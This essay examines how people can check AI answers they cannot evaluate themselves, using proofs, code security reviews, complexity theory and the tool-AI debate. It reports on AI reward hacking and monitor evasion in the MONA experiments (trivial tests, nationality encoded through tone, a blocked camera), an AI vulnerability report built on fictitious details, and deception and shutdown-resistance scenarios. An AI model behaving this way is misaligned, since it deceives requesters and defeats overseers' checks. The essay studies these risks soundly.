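# Short AI requests whose answers the requester cannot evaluate

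## Requests, answers and checks

A person can now ask an AI system for expert work in a single sentence, such as proving a theorem, checking whether code is secure, or designing a molecule that blocks a particular protein. The requester, the person who asks for the work and decides whether to use it, may have no way to judge the answer.

The answer to the theorem request is a proof, a chain of steps written in English and symbols that leads from accepted facts to the theorem. To judge it, the requester has to follow every step, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. Testing examples is often not enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum number of pairs to grow barely faster than n. The model's argument gives arrangements, for arbitrarily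 large n, with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the argument and calculated an explicit ε of about 6 × 10^-38 for their version. No drawing or computer count of points could reveal a difference that small, so someone has to read the proof. Nine mathematicians put their names to the simplified, human-verified version.

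An AI asked to find flaws in code returns a list of suspected flaws or an empty list. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, received an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service. It listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the package contained a separate report for each finding, reproducers (inputs or small programs that trigger the fault) and in many cases a suggested patch. A maintainer can run the reproducer, but must then decide whether the fault is useful to an attacker, and many bugs are not. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days per issue. This work can be worthwhile. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg,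 2026) credits engineers at the security company Aisle, and their AI-powered tools, with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year. If the list is empty, the maintainer has no reproducer to run.

The molecule request gets the shortest answer. A small molecule fits on one line of chemical notation, and a designed protein on a few lines of letters, one for each amino acid. Nobody can tell just by reading this text whether the molecule will block its target. Someone has to make it, measure whether it binds, test whether it still works in living cells and, if it is to become a medicine, find out in animals and then in people what else it does. Software can predict some of this, but the requester then has to evaluate the prediction too.

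### Specification, evaluation and certificates

A one-sentence request can carry a long specification, which is everything it states or implies about what counts as a good answer. The theorem request states nearly all of its specification, because a proof either establishes the theorem or does not. "Secure" is vaguer, because it doesn't specify which attackers and settings matter, or whether a crash counts if no attacker can benefit from it. The molecule request omits most of what the requester wants, since a substance that blocks the protein but poisons the patient would satisfy the request as worded.

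Evaluation, or checking, means finding out whether a given answer is good. A check can reject a good answer, which wastes work. It can also lead to false acceptance, in which a bad answer passes and someone uses it. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model's attempts at the ten research problems of a mathematics challenge called First Proof. It at first believed that the attempt on problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community (OpenAI, 2026). If someone had built on the proof in the meantime, this would have been a false acceptance. Experts examined OpenAI's answer, but a requester working alone usually has no expert to do so.

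A certificate is something delivered with an answer that lets a checker confirm the answer with far less work than it took to produce. The strongest kind in mathematics is a formal proof, in which a program can check every step. Most mathematicians write these proofs in a language called Lean. A reproducer for a software fault is a partial certificate because it shows that the fault exists but not whether it matters. The molecule has no comparable certificate. Laboratory measurements could accompany it, but someone would already have had to do the laborious checking to obtain them.

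### Four quantities

The length of a request, the length of its answer, the effort of producing the answer and the effort of checking it are separate quantities, so one cannot be inferred from another. Cases from 2026 include short requests that took a lot of work to answer and long answers that were easy to check.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. This figure appears to leave out failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems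 to get those 372, so if every attempt cost the same, each success cost nearly eleven times as much. Earlier in the year, Anthropic also used casual prompts in its search for weaknesses in cryptography, writing in one that the team was "not looking for low hanging fruit". The search used $100,000 worth of tokens (the units of text by which developers measure model use), according to Willison (2026). That sum covered a whole search rather than one result, so the comparison is loose, but the cost would have been hard to guess from the wording of the prompts.

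A long request can also have a short specification. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns graphs, meaning dots joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if removing any single line from a graph never cuts one part off from another, one can choose loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. The prompt was much longer than that statement. Most of it was scaffolding to make the model put in the effort, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. It instructed the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before even thinking of giving up. These instructions added almost nothing about what a good proof would be. The proof was short, which surprised Noga Alon, one of the mathematicians who had studied the unit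 distance result.

The length of an answer also doesn't determine how much work it takes to check. One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. It proves that none of those zeros has a real part above 7/8. Unlike most of the other results, this one did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. The paper has a formal version in Lean, which states the theorem in nine lines. A specialist can compare those lines with the intended claim and let the computer check the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that machines had checked all 17 million lines of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the day after its release in November. However, that proof came from months of guided work, not from one short request.

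Certificates also take effort to produce, and they vary a good deal in size. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns research papers into formal proofs. The system needed 5,713 lines of Lean for the cycle double cover proof and 14,831 for the unit distance proof, for which another system used roughly 33,000. The 14,831-line proof still assumes two older theorems, and people compared the wording of both with the published sources by hand. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean certificate, and somebody has to read the mathematics to check the rest. Leech and colleagues added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

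The shortest answer about code can be the hardest to check. A security review that lists no vulnerabilities may be one line long, and the direct way to test it is to search the code again. In August 2026, Aisle's system found six vulnerabilities in curl within days, at a time when two AI reviewers had nothing more to report, according to the vendor's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The length of a review also depends heavily on the tool. AISafe, which sells code auditing, compared several AI reviewers, including its own product, on a file-hosting program called Gokapi. The reviewers had the same code and goal, but the shortest review had one finding and the longest had 44, of which AISafe classed 11 as false alarms.

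A producer can do more work so that the checker has less to do. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains that the company designed its reviewer to validate its findings before a person spends time on them. (SAST, static application security testing, is an older family of tools that scan source code without running it.) Validation makes the listed findings easier to judge, but it doesn't help the person detect flaws missing from the list.

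Of the three requests, the one for a molecule has the largest gap between the effort of asking and the effort of checking. The request and the answer are each one line, and the computing takes perhaps hours, but the molecule then needs months of laboratory work before anyone knows much about it. If it has to work in patients, testing takes years.

### How checks shape the model

Developers use checks to train language models, before anyone types a request. A developer first trains a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then trains it further on tasks. For many of these tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training procedure adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers don't need the ratings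 when a program can check the answer, for example by testing whether a final number matches the known solution, whether code passes its tests, or whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof.

Training reinforces the answers that pass its checks. A requester who misses a flaw accepts one bad answer, but a training check that misses the same flaw may accept thousands like it, making the trained model more likely to produce them.

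Leike (2023), then working on alignment at OpenAI, said in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that models can take on harder tasks as AI improves, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected RLHF to start failing once the models' tasks passed that limit, for example when a model writes an entire code base containing subtle bugs that its reviewers will miss. Models now routinely produce work that most of their users cannot judge. Automatic checks have taken over some of the evaluation in mathematics and programming, but only where someone can write the check. For other work, researchers look to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

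### Error, flattery and deception

An AI system is aligned if it does what its user intends. A bad answer does not by itself show misalignment, because a system can work towards exactly what the user wanted and make an honest error, as mathematicians often do. Less than a day after posting 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs and call this normal for frontier mathematics. They are probably right, and nothing in either account suggests more than honest error.

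A model may also shape an answer to please the judge, without intending to mislead, because training rewarded answers that looked right to the person or system scoring them. In deliberate deception, the model has worked out that its answer is bad, or is not what the user wanted, and presents it as good so that the user will accept it. Leike raised a possibility of this sort, as a worry rather than an observation, that a model might come to know better than its supervisors which tasks they could evaluate, and do as it liked on the others.

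The requester, who sees only the answer, can seldom tell which of these has happened. Stenberg's talk includes an AI-written report of a curl vulnerability in which the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all fictitious. The slide is headed "LIES", but the text of such a report cannot show whether the model was confused, had learned what a convincing vulnerability report looks like, or was trying to mislead. A curl maintainer could at least search for the function and find that it did not exist, but someone who had only asked whether the code was secure might have believed the whole report.

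The cause of an error affects which checks will catch it. Honest errors occur in many places, so a second attempt or a spot check will catch some of them. Errors shaped by training tend to occur where the judge does not look. A system trying to deceive would adapt to whatever check it expected.

None of this depends much on the length of the request. Someone who asks for a proof in one sentence has little opportunity to ask for the wrong thing, which is useful. But evaluating the 199-page answer is harder than stating the theorem. It is unclear what a short request still gains if the requester cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

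## The argument that short requests are safer

The argument that short requests are safer predates the language models that now receive them. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was trying to work out how to give a future superhuman AI goals that would be good for humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that even a carefully designed goal would probably end in disaster, because nobody could test it before the system began to act on it. He thought the institute had neglected a safer design, tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best serve a stated purpose, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. His main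 example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, doubted that tool AI was as simple as it sounded but later developed a related idea. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not take the form of a single goal-directed agent. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform tasks, including developing new systems. Together they could eventually do everything people can do, and more. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler said such a service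 does what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

These proposals concern tasks that have an end, whatever the length of the request. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the four-word order "Paint all cars pink" as an example that a badly designed system might follow by filling everything it could ever reach with pink cars. The prompt for the cycle double cover proof was long, but it asked for one proof. Still, brevity and limited scope often go together, since someone who asks in one sentence for a proof, a security review or a molecule usually wants one thing.

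### Fewer unstated wishes

A requester has less to specify when a task affects fewer things. In Arbital's example of curing cancer, the system would have to know that killing the patients doesn't count as a cure, and that other serious side effects are also unacceptable. This is hard to convey, but probably easier than conveying everything that people value. Arbital suggests that moving from an independent system to a task-directed one might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A task-directed system can also ask the user what an order means, before or during the task, if it notices that the order is ambiguous.

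Drexler was more optimistic. He held that people can describe and limit a bounded objective without a formal specification, because the system can use its understanding of language and a model of what people generally approve of to supply much of what the request leaves out. This view has held up well, since language models now fill in many ordinary conditions that users don't state.

### Fewer occasions to act

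A pure tool never acts, and a system built for one task needs only the powers that task requires. A program that searches for proofs needs no email account, and a code reviewer can work on a copy of the code without permission to change the original. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the approach as avoiding a dangerous search rather than making sure it returns the right answer. He also warned that good limits are harder to design than they look, partly because a system can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

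Collecting information is a borderline case, because a system may have to act in the world to get it. Karnofsky proposed that a tool should treat its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool could explain what it would collect and how, and leave the decision to a person.

An answer can also do harm through the person who reads it. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) repeats a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system, which only displays text, reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions a less drastic possibility, that a system's answers might steer users towards asking easy and useless questions.

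Short wording does not by itself limit what an AI can do. One sentence could authorise as many agents as the long cycle double cover prompt did, and what those agents can reach depends on their permissions.

### No long-run goal to protect

A system that pursues a distant outcome has reasons to avoid being shut down, to gather resources and to mislead people who might interfere. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no such reasons, because it has no overall aim. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect deliberate deception. Drexler's later essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* makes a similar point about current systems, which apply their intelligence to a task when someone prompts them. According to the essay, a system can be very capable without having goals of its own.

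Whether a particular model is like this depends more on its training than on the request. If developers reward a model for the final result of a task with many steps, it can learn to do something early on that makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and tested a way to remove the incentive for it. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise

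reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

To give approval, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only plans that make sense to the overseer.

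The team at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its training scores were high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model had lower training scores but wrote better code.

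In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more critically than the Welsh applicant's. The monitor caught almost none of this. The MONA-trained model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

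The third setting was a simple grid game in which a program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. With a long planning horizon, the program learned to obstruct the camera with one block so it could score with both. With MONA, it scored once, as intended.

These results favour bounded tasks, because the method worked in each case even though the overseer could not recognise the trick. However, the evidence comes from two two-step tasks and a toy game, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes one incentive to misbehave without guaranteeing good behaviour. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognised each expected test and returned a stored answer. This matters a good deal for short requests, because a 199-page proof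 given in answer to one question is, in effect, a single step.

### A person deciding between steps

The user of a tool can look at a suggestion, reject it and ask for another. Karnofsky argued more broadly that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and short tasks provide feedback more often. Drexler likewise thought human oversight added value to design work, and proposed that systems list options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. Drexler thought a system need not aim to get its advice accepted, although competition might still favour systems whose messages are misleadingly attractive.

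MONA clearly shows that the safety of short requests depends on the person's judgement. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision. The trained model started passing on the applicant's nationality again. The protection had come from approving steps because they looked sensible in advance, and it disappeared when approval depended on results. The researchers therefore advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Even then, the model has an incentive to make the approver think well of the current step.

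A system trained on such approval may miss good actions that its overseer does not understand. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have found it, because an overseer who could not see the point of the move would not have rewarded it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

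In an exchange with Yudkowsky below the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the value of human involvement. He argued that people would soon be overwhelmed if they had to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, particularly if each decision required advice from other AI systems that also had to consult people. He suggested a system that usually predicts what instruction a person would give and asks only occasionally. If its predictions were accurate, it would be about as safe as one that always asked.

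Yudkowsky thought this assumed too much, because a powerful search for proposals that people would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He expected it to be easier to build a system that avoids unnecessary effects and reports the large effects it expects, so that a person can check them. Christiano was probably right about the cost of asking people. Yudkowsky had observed in his reply to Karnofsky that most software acts without asking, because human advice is too expensive or adds too little, and that a computer does not request permission each time it reallocates memory. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to both designs, since a person can approve a bad proposal and an accurate prediction of that person's judgment will include the same mistake.

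### Conditions hidden in a short sentence

The best-known argument against trusting a short request is a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A person in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The person sets it to get the mother as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the person rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes one disaster, but the person also cares about burns, trauma and, somewhat less, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality.

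This conclusion is too strong for many requests, and the story depends on how strongly the device favors some outcomes over others. The pump makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the device accepts it. If a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily a thousand times more likely than a suitable explosion, the explosion becomes the more likely result only if the device is more than a thousand times as likely to accept it. Task-directed AI relies partly on this kind of restraint, since a system that stops when the result is good enough has less reason to look for extreme solutions.

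In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky denied having argued that AI would be unable to understand human values. The story is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much a system's goals would need to include. A model may understand that the mother should survive without having been trained to make her survival a goal.

The second well-known example comes from a 2018 interview that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. Yudkowsky proposed asking an AI to make two strawberries that are identical cell by cell, though not molecule by molecule, and put them on a plate. The request raises no obvious moral question, but fulfilling it would require new and sophisticated biotechnology. To make success more certain, a very capable system might build other superintelligences, prevent people from shutting it down or surround the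 strawberries with fortresses. Yudkowsky thought that getting the strawberries without side effects like these was at least 90 per cent of the alignment problem.

Better wording would not remove most of that difficulty. In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky separates the problem of conveying that one wants a real strawberry, not a plastic one, from the problem of ensuring that the system does not mug somebody to get it. The interview adds the deeper problem that current training methods may not give a highly capable system the goal its developers chose. A short request can help convey what one wants, but it does little about this training problem.

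For most requests today, the hidden conditions are more ordinary and the requester can add them, for example by asking for a molecule that is not poisonous. The harder case is a requester who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI interview is a medieval person looking at the design for an air conditioner. The request for a cooler room is fine, but the person doesn't know the physical laws that the machine uses, so they cannot tell whether it would work.

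### The two factors

For a requester to use a bad answer, the system must produce one and the check must let it through. The probability is therefore

P(bad answer used) = P(answer is bad) × P(it passes the check, given that it is bad).

Shortening a request mainly lowers the chance that the answer is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 per cent of answers to long requests are bad, compared with 11 per cent of answers to short ones. The table shows the share of answers that would be both bad and used, with a strong check and with a weak one.

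| | Check catches 95% of bad answers | Check catches 20% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long request, 18% bad | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Short request, 11% bad | 0.55% | 8.8% |

With the same check, the short request leads to about two fifths fewer bad answers in use than the long one. But the long request with the strong check leads to only about a tenth as many as the short request with the weak check. The short request could match that if it produced bad answers only about 1.1 per cent of the time, or if its check caught about 92 per cent of bad answers instead of 20 per cent. Which change is easier depends on whether the answer is much easier to check than to produce.

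The advantage of a short request may be smaller than the table suggests, because the two factors are not independent. Suppose that 7 of the 18 bad answers in every hundred come from misunderstanding the long request, and the other 11 are wrong on the substance. Requesters know what they meant, so they might catch 90 per cent of the misunderstandings but only 20 per cent of the substantive errors. They would then use 0.7 + 8.8 = 9.5 bad answers per hundred. The short request removes the misunderstandings and leaves 8.8. It reduces the number of bad answers by 39 per cent but the number that are used by only 7 per cent, because the requester would have caught most of the errors it prevents.

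Having fewer unstated wishes therefore still helps when the check is weak, though perhaps not much. It would also help if the AI had no long-run goal, since that would remove one motive for deception, but a requester who cannot judge the answers has little means of confirming this.

Limits on action lose the least value when the requester's check is weak. They reduce the damage a system can do directly, which the formula leaves out. A code reviewer without permission to change the code cannot insert a vulnerability, even if nobody understands its report. But its report could be false, and a company that relies on a false report will still release vulnerable software.

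Having a person approve each step adds little safety if that person cannot tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose a project is divided into ten short requests, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of a bad answer. A person who catches 95 per cent of bad answers has about a 5 per cent chance of using at least one, while a person who catches 20 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance, despite having approved every step. Smaller steps would reduce that risk if they contained fewer errors or if people could judge them more accurately. Farquhar and colleagues made the second condition part of their advice.

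## Which answers are easier to check than to produce

Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid in a minute or two. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives this example and an opposite one, the claim that a diet is healthy, which takes a moment to make and years to test. If most expert work were like sudoku, requesters could safely ask for work far beyond their own ability.

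The intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one has a precise form in computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Short certificates and the class NP

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know. Finding them by trying each prime number in turn takes nearly 8,700 divisions, but someone who already has the answer, 89,681 and 96,079, can confirm it on paper in a few minutes.

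The gap between checking a factorization and finding one widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) treats factoring as the standard example of an answer that takes a split second to check and can be practically impossible to find. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that the security company RSA published as a challenge. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it with Claude on 19 September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Multiplying the two 135-digit factors by the method taught in schools takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. Finding them was a large project. RSA-250, which is 20 digits shorter and held the record until that month, took roughly 2,700 years of processor time to factor in 2020.

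The evidence for an answer that is easier to check than to produce can fit on two lines. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September, and *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives the larger factor. Anyone can divide RSA-260 by that number and confirm that there is no remainder.

Complexity theorists use certificates like this one to define a class of problems called NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure V and a polynomial p (a formula such as n² or n³ + 5n) for which the following holds for every question x of length n:

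the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate c, no longer than p(n), such that V accepts x and c within p(n) steps.

"Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" is in NP, because the factor is the certificate. The definition of NP doesn't limit how much work it takes to find the certificate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Everything in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

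Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check. Nobody has proved this, and the question is known as the P versus NP problem. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, but decades of effort have not produced a fast method for ordinary computers.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI system helped to find an answer of this kind to a well-known question in algebra. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several complex numbers and return the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Where the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that each nearby output comes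 from only one nearby input. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), the conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original completely. In the example the determinant is always 1, and sending (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes the map.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

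To check the map, a reader works out nine derivatives, combines them into the determinant and sees whether every term containing a variable cancels. The reader then checks that two different inputs give the same output, which shows that nothing can undo the map. A patient student could do this, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code that does it by computer. Ramos and colleagues also verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

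Confirming the answer does not require understanding it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) later tried to explain why the map looks as it does. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but could not explain their coefficients. Mathematicians might want that explanation, but someone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true does not need it.

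### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people draw too much from examples like these. He points out that NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the examples show only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

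Wentworth's counterexample is a request for a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since the program can just print a word and stop. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. *The Halting Problem*, a page from the University of Waterloo, proves this by contradiction. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it in a new program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when fed its own text. If the answer is yes, the new program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it halts. When fed its own text, the new program would therefore halt if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

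Running a program and waiting does not settle whether it halts, because nobody can calculate in general how long to wait. *computability and complexity* explains this using "busy beavers". Only finitely many programs of a given length take no input, so one of those that halt runs longest. If a checker could always calculate that longest time, it could tell whether any program of that length halts by running it a little longer.

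Even a few lines of code can be hard to judge. Har-Peled (2020) uses the example of weird numbers in lecture slides. A number is weird if its proper divisors add up to more than the number, but no subset of them adds up to exactly that number. The number 70 is weird, but in 2020 nobody knew whether any odd number was. It is easy to write a program that tries the odd numbers in order and stops at the first weird one, but deciding whether it halts requires knowing whether an odd weird number exists.

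### Sending the answer back

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Paul Christiano compared the halting example to an ordinary request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can see that a twelve-inch pile is tall enough. Checking a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would require very precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of what "tall" means, but the requester can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a halting program can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and ask for another. Christiano thought people's confidence in checking came mostly from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing it and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

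Wentworth answered that borderline cases were a side issue. Checking becomes hard when the check has to work for every possible input, especially if an adversary may choose the input. A producer who wants to deceive will look for an answer that the requester won't recognise as doubtful and so won't send back. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. Almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

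Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He said that to delegate work to AI, people need a meaningful chance of catching fraud but don't have to catch all of it. He accepted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He thought this was because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that AI systems could point out flaws, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has identified it.

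Wentworth doubted that the absence of such examples meant much, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano suggested looking for problems that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred. He had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out. This is decent evidence about tricks that people devise for a contest, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system could hide.

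Other critics objected that the halting theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, whereas a requester has one particular program to judge. On this view the example matters only if somebody can write a particular halting program more easily than others can verify that it halts. Such programs seem to exist. One commenter pointed out that anyone can multiply two large primes, but confirming that the result has exactly two prime factors appears to require factoring it. Suppose a program factors the result by trial division, stops if it finds exactly two prime factors and otherwise runs forever. Its author knows that it halts. A checker could wait longer than the age of the universe for it to stop, unless given the factors, which take only a moment to check.

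Providing the certificate therefore removes the difficulty in this case, and a requester can insist on it. Another commenter proposed asking for a program together with a proof that it halts, and rejecting any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out more generally that if a known, reliable procedure produces the answers to a problem, a checker can run the same procedure, so checking an answer never has to be harder than producing it. This is of limited help with an AI system, because nobody knows its procedure to be reliable, and running it again only gives a second opinion.

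Christiano made the stronger argument about halting. His remedy, rejecting answers that are hard to check, works well when there are many good answers and some are obviously good, as with piles of sand. It works less well when someone wants a proof of a particular theorem and every proof is long, because rejecting all the hard-to-check proofs may leave none.

### Properties that are easy to check

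Wentworth's stronger objection is that people may care about properties they can't easily check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers ordinary goods in his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

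Critics responded that people can tell that a bottle is watertight, or that a grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make either. Anyone can also sit in a chair and tell whether it feels comfortable. Wentworth gave the example of a desk and screen that keep the neck at a slightly awkward angle. The person adjusts without noticing, their neck hurts hours later, and they have to do some investigating to find out why. A buyer can get a chair with every easily verified property and still have a sore neck.

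One commenter thought this standard too demanding because buyers have limited time and want goods that improve their lives, so it hardly matters that an unlimited investigation would reveal something better. This seems right for chairs, but the argument is weaker when an unchecked property could do serious harm, as when a molecule blocks its target but damages the liver. The objection has much less force for a theorem, since a correct proof of the intended statement gives the requester nearly everything they asked for.

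### Four kinds of answer

How hard an answer is to check depends a good deal on what it claims. An answer may present something that was found, give a step-by-step argument, claim that nothing of a certain kind exists, or predict what will happen in the physical world.

When an AI is asked to find an object, such as the factors of RSA-896, the Jacobian map or an input that makes a program crash, a checker can test the object directly. It doesn't matter how the AI found it or whether the AI is trustworthy. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers only questions of this sort, and suggests asking it what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and where to find the remains that would verify the answer. The search area is vast, but an investigator with the right coordinates could go and look.

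A request for a theorem usually produces a step-by-step argument. Checking it means following each step, which takes more work when the argument is longer or the steps require more expertise, but is still usually far easier than finding the proof. Har-Peled describes a program that generates every possible string of symbols and runs a proof checker on each until it finds a valid proof. Each check is easy, but with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10^2000 strings of a thousand symbols to try. If the AI writes a formal proof, software can check it; otherwise, somebody has to read it. A request about a theorem can also end in a found object, as with the Jacobian conjecture. The unit distance disproof needed an argument because it describes arrangements of arbitrarily many points.

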